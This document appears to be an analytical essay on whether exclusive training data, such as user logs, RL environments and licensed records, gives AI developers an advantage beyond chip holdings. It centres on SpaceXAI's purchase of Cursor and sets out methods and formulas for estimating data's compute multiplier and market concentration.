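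OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before it goes public, and that SpaceX may hope to rent computing capacity to OpenAI.

A code editor that offers every leading model can record how programmers react to all of them, and its logs contain the models' answers. If SpaceXAI could train on those answers, OpenAI would be supplying a competitor with material for distillation. The companies have not published the restrictions that protect model outputs, so outsiders can't tell how much of the log data SpaceXAI may use.

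### Lasting advantage, complement or equaliser?

People who see data as a lasting advantage can cite xAI, which before the deal had chips, money and staff hired from Cursor but still lagged in coding. The search-engine evidence also supports this view for small companies, since more data keeps improving results for rare queries long after it has stopped improving them for common ones.

The results since the purchase are less supportive. Cursor reports that on its own benchmark, CursorBench 4.0, Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 51.8%, so Anthropic did better without owning Cursor. Anthropic presumably gets much of the same kind of information from its own popular coding agent, Claude Code. If two companies can each learn the same skill from their own users, neither needs the other's logs. A lead of this kind may keep out developers without a large product while giving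 little advantage over those that have one.

General scores also suggest that no developer has a large exclusive advantage. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six developers with a model above 50 on its index in mid-July, up from two in early June. The top three models came from three developers and scored within three points of each other. Developers with very different user bases and data licences had reached nearly the same scores, though a broad average can hide large differences in particular fields.

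Cursor's account best fits the idea that data mainly benefits developers who have compute. Cursor already had the logs when it called compute its bottleneck, and it said that each increase in compute had produced a significantly more capable model. The market-research firm IDC (2026) also says that limited access to compute had held back Cursor's models and that the purchase removed this limit. Cursor had reason to stress the shortage because it was announcing a deal for compute, but its claim is supported by the fact that it gave SpaceX an option on the entire company.

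The RL experiments also support the view that data and compute are complements. A large collection of tasks is of little use to a developer that lacks the compute for rollouts, and extra rollouts on too few tasks lead to overfitting. Complements don't have to increase concentration, because a company with data can trade with one that has chips. SpaceX and Cursor traded, then merged, which put both resources under one owner.

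The case that data can make up for less hardware rests on Cursor's Composer models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. Like Composer 2, it started from Kimi K2.5, so Cursor got an expensive pretrained model for free and added its own data and RL. Cursor could then compete in this one field with companies that had far more chips. But it has not disclosed the additional training data or compute, and its agent software also improves the score, so its data may account for only part of the result.

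### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag of open-weight models is a common measure of how quickly developers with fewer chips catch up. It is how long ago a closed model first reached the score of the best model that anyone can download.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 57 on the Intelligence Index. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (59), released about a week earlier, and Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June, scored higher. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56. Closed models had therefore passed 57 only in June, so Kimi K3 trailed them by roughly a month.

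That figure makes open models look closer than they usually are, because it comes from the day after a strong open release, and the lag grows again until the next one. Four weeks later, Claude Opus 5 led with 63, while Kimi K3 was just below Grok 4.6's 61. Some older models' scores had been revised upward by then, so the July and August numbers can't be compared directly, but the gap was still only a few points. A general index may also miss weaknesses in rare skills or long tasks.

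A short lag between American and Chinese models makes it unlikely that exclusive data gives American companies a long lead in general ability. But Chinese developers may not have had equally good data of their own. They have bought training environments from American vendors, and the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. If distillation explains much of the catching up, exclusive data did improve the American models, but competitors copied the gains too quickly for the lead to last.

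### Why data and chips end up in the same hands

A company needs chips to collect user logs because it has to run its model for every request, and it can't learn from interactions it turns away. In early 2026, demand for Claude Code had grown so fast that Anthropic had to raise prices and restrict usage, according to *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.? (2026)*. It loosened the limits as soon as it had arranged to rent Colossus.

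Developers use compute on RL environments even before training begins, because they run models on them to find broken tasks and ways to cheat. In an extreme case, agents built environments for Grok 4.5, and compute replaced the work of whole teams. Rewriting web pages into synthetic text uses more compute. A developer with many chips can therefore make some of the data it lacks. Developers may also have to leave some of their data unused if they have few chips.

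Revenue also links data and hardware. Subscribers pay for the chips that serve them, and some let the company train on their conversations. The same revenue can buy data licences and expert-written training tasks.

The rental market strengthens the link between users and hardware by moving chips from a company with few users to companies with many. SpaceXAI had more capacity than its own products needed, so it rented some to developers with more demand. According to Park (2026), Google pays $920 million a month and Anthropic pays about $1.25 billion. That is about $26 billion a year, more than eight times the $3.2 billion that SpaceX's AI business earned in 2025. Axios' *Scoop* on the launch of Grok 4.5 adds that SpaceXAI trained the model on the same pool of capacity, and that as its needs grow it may have to choose between renting out chips and using them itself.

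A simple formula shows what this does to a table of chips. Suppose the multiplier that a developer gets from its data rises with its compute, in proportion to C^k. Its effective compute is then proportional to

C × C^k = C^(1 + k)

If k is 0.25, a developer with ten times a competitor's compute has about 18 times as much effective compute. The chip table would then rank developers correctly but understate the leader's advantage. Nobody has measured k, and it could be negative if good curation and cheap open models help small developers most.

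The link between data and hardware also makes it hard to find the effect of data by comparing companies. A developer with a popular product would have more data, revenue and chips than its competitors even if the data did nothing for its models. So if companies with more users have better models, that is weak evidence that user data improved the models.

### Where they come apart

The effects of data and chips are easiest to tell apart when a company has built up one but not the other, as xAI and Cursor had. Such gaps may not last, because a company without chips can rent them on flexible terms, although no comparable market exists for a competitor's user logs. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, a start-up that develops open models, agreed to pay $150 million a month for part of the Colossus 2 data centre from July 2026 through 2029. The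 deal would total $6.3 billion over the full term, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice after the first three months.

A data-rich company that rents chips risks depending on a competitor. Reflection rents from a company that also sells AI models and could take the chips back in a few months.

Cheap models weaken the link between how many users a developer can serve and how much compute it has. Willison reproduces an Artificial Analysis chart in which DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 50 at about $0.03 per task, while Grok 4.5 scores a few points higher at $0.31. A developer whose model costs a tenth as much to run can serve ten times as many requests on the same budget and collect ten times as many logs.

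Government bodies such as tax agencies, health services and police forces hold records that the law may forbid them to sell, and they can decide which developers get access. The study of Chinese face-recognition companies showed that such access can lead a company to produce more commercial products, even if it didn't start with more customers than its rivals. A government with few advanced chips could therefore favour a domestic developer when granting access, or adapt an open-weight model on its own computers so that the records never leave its control. Any advantage would probably be limited to fields such as taxation and medicine.

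Specialised companies are in a similar position. A law publisher or an engineering firm can adapt an open-weight model to its archive with very little compute. Composer 2.5 uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token. By the usual approximation, training a model of that design on 10 billion tokens of private records takes

6 × 32 billion × 10 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about 1/260,000 the size of the largest pretraining runs. RL would add to the total, perhaps by a lot, but the company still avoids pretraining.

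Model rankings in professional fields already differ from the general ranking. In the comparison Cursor published with Grok 4.7, Grok 4.7 completed 19.6% of a set of legal tasks from the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, while Fable 5.1 completed 6.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.5%. On a test of clinical reasoning, Grok 4.7 scored 56.7%, below Sol at 60.5% and Fable 5.1 at 62.1%. Cursor does not explain the legal result, which could come from exclusive data, better environments or software that suits the test. But with differences this large, chip holdings are a poor guide to who leads in law or medicine, even when they are a good guide to general ability.

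Most companies and governments that rely on their own records would still need a strong base model from someone else. They stay independent of hardware only as long as developers with many chips keep publishing model weights or selling access on terms that allow training on those records.

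## How could an analyst estimate the effect of data?

To convert chip holdings into effective compute, an analyst needs a compute multiplier for each developer's data. No frontier developer publishes one, so the analyst has to estimate it from training experiments, the scores of released models, company budgets, changes in who can use a dataset, or differences between fields.

### Swap the data and keep the recipe

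The most direct way to value a dataset is to train the same model with and without it. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* used this method on public corpora. To value a private archive the same way, an analyst needs a fixed recipe, a benchmark and enough chips to repeat the runs at several compute budgets. The multiplier is again the ratio of the budgets that reach the same score.

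Chance can distort the result, because two runs with the same data and settings start from different random weights and read the text in a different order. *DataDecide* (2025), a public set of 1,050 models, covers 25 ways of preparing data at 14 model sizes, with three random seeds for each combination. At a billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs that differed only in their seed was as high as 2 percentage points for some datasets.

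Suppose that tenfold compute adds 10 points on the benchmark. With one run per dataset, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and an error of that size would make a true multiplier of 1 look like 1.9. Three runs per dataset reduce the standard error to 1.6 points, but an error of that size would still change the estimated multiplier by a factor of about 1.5. Single runs are therefore enough to detect a multiplier of 10 but not one of 1.5.

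Training settings can also bias the comparison. Results depend heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Patel and Han searched for good learning rates at five combinations of model size and amount of text, but they had no budget to tune everything else. They expect the true uncertainty about their model recipes to be larger than their error bars. An analyst who tunes the settings on the new dataset and then reuses them for the old dataset will overstate the new dataset's value.

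With synthetic text, the analyst also has to decide which compute to count. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to write up to 16 paraphrases of each document, and did not count the compute for this as training compute. By the usual approximations, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and running a model takes 2. Reading a document and writing a paraphrase of the same length therefore takes about 4 FLOP per parameter for each token of new text. If the paraphrasing model is as large as the one in training, and all the training text consists of paraphrases, the uncounted compute equals two-thirds of the training compute. Counting it would reduce a reported multiplier of 2 to 1.2. The multiplier would rise back toward 2 if the developer reused the paraphrases in later runs.

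A result at one scale may not hold at another. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on 23 versions of a corpus. They found that deduplicating, filtering and rewriting the text changed the scaling behaviour, so an analyst needs to compare two datasets at several training budgets to see whether the gap between them is widening or closing.

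The same design works for RL if the analyst keeps the starting model and the number of rollouts fixed and changes only the environments. No finite compute multiplier exists for scores that the model could never reach by training in the old environments.

Only the owner of exclusive data can run the experiment. An outsider can try a public substitute, such as open-source code in place of a company's private repositories, but unlike the private code, the substitute may overlap with the model's existing training data.

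### Compare released models with their compute

An outsider can also work backwards from finished models. This requires a capability score and an estimate of training compute for each model in a sample of similar age. The analyst fits a line

score = a + b × log₁₀(training compute)

and measures how far each model lies above or below it. That distance is the residual, and it converts into a multiplier:

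multiplier = 10^(residual ÷ b)

Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 index points, so b is 10, and one developer's model scores 3 points above the line. The model's multiplier is then 10^(3/10), or about 2. Mertens and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation to estimate company factors.

Like those factors, the multiplier of 2 covers everything the developer does differently, not just its data, and it may partly reflect training aimed at the benchmark. The residual can change sign depending on the test. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge suggests that Llama 2 probably still beats the much newer Qwen3 at knowing obscure forum posts from 2008, because Llama 2's developers filtered their web data so lightly.

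Distillation is particularly hard to remove. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic estimates 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and that these customers probably include AI developers training on Claude's answers. Anthropic's revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, and 5% of that is about $1.65 billion. If a tenth of that $1.65 billion paid for training data at $15 per million tokens, it would have bought 11 trillion tokens. A developer that used such text would have a large positive residual, some of which would come from Anthropic's compute and data.

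Errors in the compute figures distort the estimate as much. Developers of closed frontier models do not disclose training compute, so analysts infer it from chip counts, training time and the price of running the model. In the example, doubling compute adds 3 points, so the entire residual disappears if the developer used twice as much compute as the analyst assumed.

### What estimates of software progress can tell an analyst

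Economists and AI researchers have applied similar statistics to the whole field to estimate how quickly better algorithms and data together reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Anson Ho collected these estimates in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI. His own 2024 study with colleagues gave a factor of 3 a year, and a later one gave 6. A 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher had a median of 16. Including error bars, the estimates ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 300 a year. Ho's best guess is about 10, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

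Some of these studies track how the compute used to reach a fixed level of capability falls over time. There are so few models at each level that a single pair can produce an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Other studies fit one formula to all the models, relating capability to compute and date. Ho's 2024 study did this and assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given time. He now calls that assumption "clearly false". It is especially unsuitable for an analyst of concentration, because it rules out the differences between developers that the analyst wants to measure.

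An analyst would still need to work out whether any of the measured progress comes from data. If compute efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Ho doubts that the two models' designs differ enough to explain that. He also points out that capabilities kept improving in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which he finds easier to explain by better data than by algorithms that work best at large scale. But he isn't sure that either explanation fits the numbers, and the estimates mostly leave out post-training.

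Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates may measure different things. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes cites three that imply the compute or cost needed for a given capability halves every six to eight months. Two concern training efficiency. The third concerns the falling cost of running open models, which Byrnes attributes mostly to distillation.

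Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises the more basic objection that the size of a training run is not independent of the quality of the developer's methods. A developer decides how large a run to do after seeing how well its methods work in small experiments. If developers with the best methods also do the largest runs, an analyst will attribute to size gains that came from the methods. The opposite can also happen, because a developer with excellent methods may stop at a modest run once it has the leading product.

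Whitfill works through a simplified case in which only the amount of training text matters. Let β measure how quickly a model's prediction error falls as the text grows, and β_year how quickly it falls with time. The yearly rate of progress is then

β_year ÷ β

Experiments with fixed algorithms put β at about 0.37, but Ho's 2024 study of released models put it near 0.04. If the experimental value is right, the study's estimate is about nine times too low and makes progress look about nine times too fast. Whitfill, who raised this criticism, calls it a first pass, and Ho and his colleagues had attributed the low value to the larger models in their sample. Ho nonetheless describes the criticism as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

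Whitfill also simulated the bias with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% when hidden quality and the amount of text had a correlation of +0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much hidden quality varies between developers, which nobody knows.

The same bias can hide a data advantage between two companies. Suppose that tenfold compute adds 8 points, and that the larger of two developers has ten times the compute of the smaller, plus exclusive data that adds 2 points. The larger developer's model then scores 10 points higher. A line through both models has a slope of 10 points per tenfold compute and leaves no residual, so the analyst concludes that the data adds nothing. The data's true compute multiplier is 10^(2/8), or about 1.8. Users, revenue and chips tend to be concentrated in the same companies, so comparisons of large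 developers with small ones probably understate the effect of data more often than they overstate it.

Whitfill suggests either running experiments or finding an event that changed how much compute developers used without changing the quality of their methods. A delayed chip delivery might qualify, as long as the developer did not improve its data while waiting.

### Infer the value from budgets

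A company's spending reveals something about what it thinks data is worth. Patel and Han propose comparing what developers spend on data suppliers with what they spend on compute and researchers. Doing so takes two budget figures and an assumption about how data and compute combine. A common choice in economics is

output = C^a × D^b

where C is compute, D is data, and the exponents a and b say how strongly output responds to each. An extra dollar of compute then adds a × output ÷ (spending on compute), and an extra dollar of data adds b × output ÷ (spending on data). A company that gets the most from its budget will balance the two, since otherwise it could gain by moving a dollar from one to the other. Setting them equal gives

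b ÷ a = spending on data ÷ spending on compute

Doubling the data multiplies output by 2^b, and multiplying compute by m multiplies output by m^a. So doubling the data is worth as much as multiplying compute by 2^(b/a).

Barber and Denain cite two figures from different companies. Anthropic discussed spending $1 billion on environments in a year, and OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026 is $19 billion. With a ratio of 1 to 19, doubling the data is equivalent to multiplying compute by 2^(1/19), or about 1.04.

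Anthropic has since published its own figures in a public filing to sell shares, made on 26 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and Anthropic's internal use of Claude. The ratio of half the $1 billion to this $5.93 billion is about 1 to 12, which gives a multiplier of 1.06.

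Spending on data is much less certain. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing VC, put Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, and forecast that developers' spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. *Feeding the machine*, a feature article on the industry, reports rough insider estimates that spending on all kinds of training data exceeded $10 billion in one year, apparently 2025, with most of it coming from about five companies. The table shows what each figure implies.

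| Spending on data | Spending on compute | Ratio | Doubling data is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion a year on environments, as Anthropic discussed | $19 billion, OpenAI's projected R&D compute for 2026 | 1 to 19 | 1.04× compute |
| $0.5 billion, half of that | $5.93 billion, Anthropic in the first half of 2026 | 1 to 12 | 1.06× |
| $0.1 billion, if Anthropic's $50 million a year grew fourfold | The same $5.93 billion | 1 to 59 | 1.01× |
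| $2 billion, a fifth of the industry's $10 billion | $9.5 billion, OpenAI's approximate R&D compute in 2025 | 1 to 5 | 1.16× |

These multipliers are much smaller than the factors of 2 to 12 from experiments on pretraining text, partly because they cover only the next doubling of data for a company that already has a great deal of it. When the ratio is 1 to 19, the same formula makes tenfold more data equivalent to only 1.13 times the compute. The formula doesn't work for a developer with no data, because it would give an output of zero.

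The method also misses data that has no price. User logs are a by-product of running a service, so a developer's most exclusive data may cost almost nothing in its accounts. Anthropic works with the laboratory-software company Benchling, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help build environments or tasks, which may not appear as spending on data. Developers have also moved more of this work in-house, where it is counted as payroll.

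Even the price paid to a vendor can be far below the data's value, because data is non-rival. Suppose an environment costs $300,000 to build and ten developers buy it for $30,000 each. It might be worth $1 million to each of them, yet none would buy a second copy. A company can keep buying chips as long as they are worth more than they cost, but it can't do this with a particular environment. The last dollar it spends on data therefore adds much more value than the last dollar it spends on chips.

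Shortages cause a similar problem. Barber and Denain heard that suppliers struggle to make more tasks without lowering quality, so developers may spend less on data than they would like. Compute is also short. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and says customer demand exceeds what it has. Neither budget therefore shows what developers would spend at today's prices if supply were not limited.

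Exclusive contracts can make the ratio overstate what data adds, because the premium for exclusivity doesn't improve the buyer's own model. But the omissions are probably larger overall, so the ratio is best read as a low estimate. It is also harder to use when published totals mix categories. For the $500 million estimate of Chinese spending, for example, EconoTimes notes that no source gives a separate figure for environments.

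### Compare before and after a change in access

When a developer suddenly gains or loses a source of data, through a purchase, a court order or a supplier's withdrawal, an analyst can compare its progress with that of developers whose access did not change. The analyst needs scores and compute for both the developer and the comparison group, before and after the change, and the slope b from the fitted line.

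Suppose a developer's score rises by 14 points after it gains access to a large archive, while its training compute grows fivefold. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, the fivefold increase accounts for 7. Other developers improved by 3 points more than their compute growth would predict, and the analyst treats those 3 points as progress shared by everyone. The remaining 4 points correspond to a compute multiplier of 10^0.4, or about 2.5.

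Comparing a developer's models before and after a change in data controls for the developer's permanent strengths, but not for anything else that changed at the same time, and usually a great deal does. When SpaceXAI gained Cursor's data, it also gained Cursor's engineers and trained a model three times as large. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compared successive models from the same family to estimate the effect of new algorithms, on the assumption that this came as close as possible to holding the training data constant. An analyst of data would have to assume the reverse, that the algorithms stayed roughly the same while the data changed. Neither assumption is safe for a new generation of a frontier model.

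An analyst could study the departure of Scale AI's customers after Meta's investment, since SemiAnalysis reports that all the large developers had bought from Scale. However, the customers chose to leave and could hire Scale's competitors, so a comparison would measure the effect of changing suppliers. That effect may be small even if the data itself is very valuable.

A good case for estimating the effect of data is a change that the developer did not time to suit its own plans and cannot easily undo. The order for Google to share search data will nearly meet this standard if it survives appeal, since a judge decided what Google must share and who can qualify. Anthropic's 2025 decision to train on consumer chats by default is a weaker case because Anthropic chose the date, but it affected many users at once and was not part of a merger or acquisition.

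Even then, timing can distort the estimate. A developer may use data informally before a deal closes, so the "before" scores already include part of the effect. Text can also take months to reach a finished model, because the developer must clean it and wait for the next training run. By the time an analyst measures the effect, competitors may have distilled the improved model, which raises the comparison group's scores and makes the data look less valuable than it was.

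### Compare fields with and without exclusive data

The last method uses differences within a single developer's models. If a company has exclusive data on taxation and none on chemistry, its lead over a competitor should be larger in taxation. The analyst calculates

(own score − competitor's score, in the field with exclusive data) − (own score − competitor's score, in other fields)

Suppose the company scores 62 on a tax test against a competitor's 54, and averages 50 against 51 in fields where neither has exclusive data. It leads by 8 points on tax and trails by 1 in the other fields, a difference of 9 points. If tenfold compute adds 15 points on the tax test, the multiplier for that field is 10^(9/15), or about 4. The 15-point figure has to come from the tax test because extra compute raises scores much more on some tests than on others.

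General advantages, such as more chips or a better network design, largely cancel out because they help in every field. The analyst doesn't need to know either company's training compute, so this method is attractive for closed models.

Comparing two developers' models across fields does not control for how much effort each developer puts into each field. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, Claude Fable 5.1's score relative to GPT-6 Astra's is 5 points better on software engineering than on the general index. The difference could come from Anthropic's coding logs, but it could equally come from more RL compute, more engineers or more purchased tasks in a field that Anthropic has chosen to prioritize. Chetan Rane of Scale AI told Kantrowitz that developers' models were diverging much more than a year earlier, because some developers were concentrating on coding, others on business customers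 and others on consumers.

An analyst can also check for leads that data can't explain. SpaceXAI has exclusive records of programmers at work, yet in Cursor's comparison Grok 4.7 trails Fable 5.1 in coding but completes nearly three times as many legal tasks. Neither company has reported that SpaceXAI has exclusive legal data. Subtracting the legal lead from the coding lead to estimate the value of Cursor's logs would give a negative number, which more likely reflects how the companies trained or tested their models than harm from the logs.

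Transfer between fields also hides part of the effect. If private code improves a model's reasoning in chemistry, subtracting the chemistry score removes that benefit from the estimate. Rane says that RL skills generalise somewhat but with "fundamental limitations", so this error is probably small for narrow fields like taxation and larger for programming.

Combining the last two methods would be stronger than using either alone. An analyst would check whether, after a developer gained access to the data, its lead over developers without access grew only in the field the data covers. For the Cursor logs, that means comparing coding and non-coding scores before and after April 2026. The larger model would raise both sets of scores, so the comparison would mostly remove its effect, but it would not remove the effect of extra RL on coding.

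### From multipliers to shares

The analyst can then use the range of multipliers to recalculate how concentrated effective compute is. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to assess mergers. It is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share, so large shares count disproportionately. A monopoly scores 10,000 and three equal companies score 3,333.

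Take three developers with 50%, 30% and 20% of training compute:

HHI = 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800

If the smallest firm has data with a multiplier of 3 and the others have a multiplier of 1, the three firms' effective compute is 50, 30 and 60. Their shares of the new total of 140 are about 35.7%, 21.4% and 42.9%, and the HHI falls to 3,571. If the largest firm has the multiplier of 3 instead, the shares are 75%, 15% and 10%, and the HHI rises to 5,950.

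| Data multiplier | Held by the largest | Held by the middle one | Held by the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,800 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| 1.2 | 4,050 | 3,734 | 3,676 |
| 1.5 | 4,432 | 3,724 | 3,554 |
| 2 | 5,022 | 3,846 | 3,472 |
| 3 | 5,950 | 4,297 | 3,571 |
| 5 | 7,089 | 5,248 | 4,136 |

A data advantage for the smallest developer reduces concentration only up to a point. The HHI is lowest at a multiplier of about 2.1, where that developer has nearly caught up with the leader. Above 2.5 the developer takes the lead, and above about 3.9 effective compute is more concentrated than raw compute. At a multiplier of 3, the HHI differs from its original value by only 6%, although the company with the fewest chips has the most effective compute. Because the HHI doesn't show which developer leads, an analyst should report the ranking as well.

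The result depends on who has the data at least as much as on how good it is. If the analyst knows only that each developer's multiplier is between 1 and 3, the HHI could be anywhere from 3,333 to 5,950. If the analyst can narrow that to between 1 and 1.5, the HHI range shrinks to about 3,470 to 4,432.

A training multiplier applies only to the chips a company uses for training and research, because better training data does not by itself let the chips that serve customers handle more requests. Tom's Hardware estimated that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If two-thirds of a developer's chips work on training and research, a multiplier of 3 on those chips raises its total effective compute by a factor of about 2.3. Likewise, a multiplier measured on coding belongs only in a table for coding.

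An analyst can't convert a share of effective compute into a share of capability, because capability has no fixed total to divide. In the example where the largest developer has 75% of effective compute and the next has 15%, the leader has five times as much, which puts it 7 points ahead at 10 index points per tenfold increase. That lead might decide which company can automate a job, or customers might hardly notice it, and the analyst can't determine which from the index. An HHI above any particular threshold is also not evidence that one company controls AI.

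### What developers could disclose

The most valuable disclosure would be a developer's test scores for a mid-sized model trained with and without its exclusive data, at two or more compute budgets, on tests that neither dataset targeted. Developers already have good reason to run such comparisons to decide what to license. They could report the compute ratio for each broad category, such as licensed text, user logs and purchased environments, without revealing any of the data. An outside auditor could check the result in private.

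Next, an analyst would need the training compute of each released model, with separate figures for pretraining, RL and generating synthetic data. A factor-of-2 error in compute can create or erase the kind of residual that a good dataset would produce, so precise scores are of little use without accurate compute figures. With the synthetic data figure, the analyst could also tell when a model looks efficient only because it was trained on another model's outputs. Developers that train on outputs from someone else's model would need to name that model.

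An analyst studying budgets lacks figures for spending on data, divided into purchases, licences and staff, with exclusive contracts listed separately. Comparisons over time would need little more than the date a developer gained access to a source, the first model that used it, and whether anyone else had it. Disclosing these details would reveal less than disclosing the contents of a contract, though the dates could still show which skills a company was working on.

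Companies may disclose some of these figures in share offerings before they report them voluntarily. Anthropic's filing included a half-year total for compute, which outsiders previously had to guess. But according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides capacity between training, research and serving customers.
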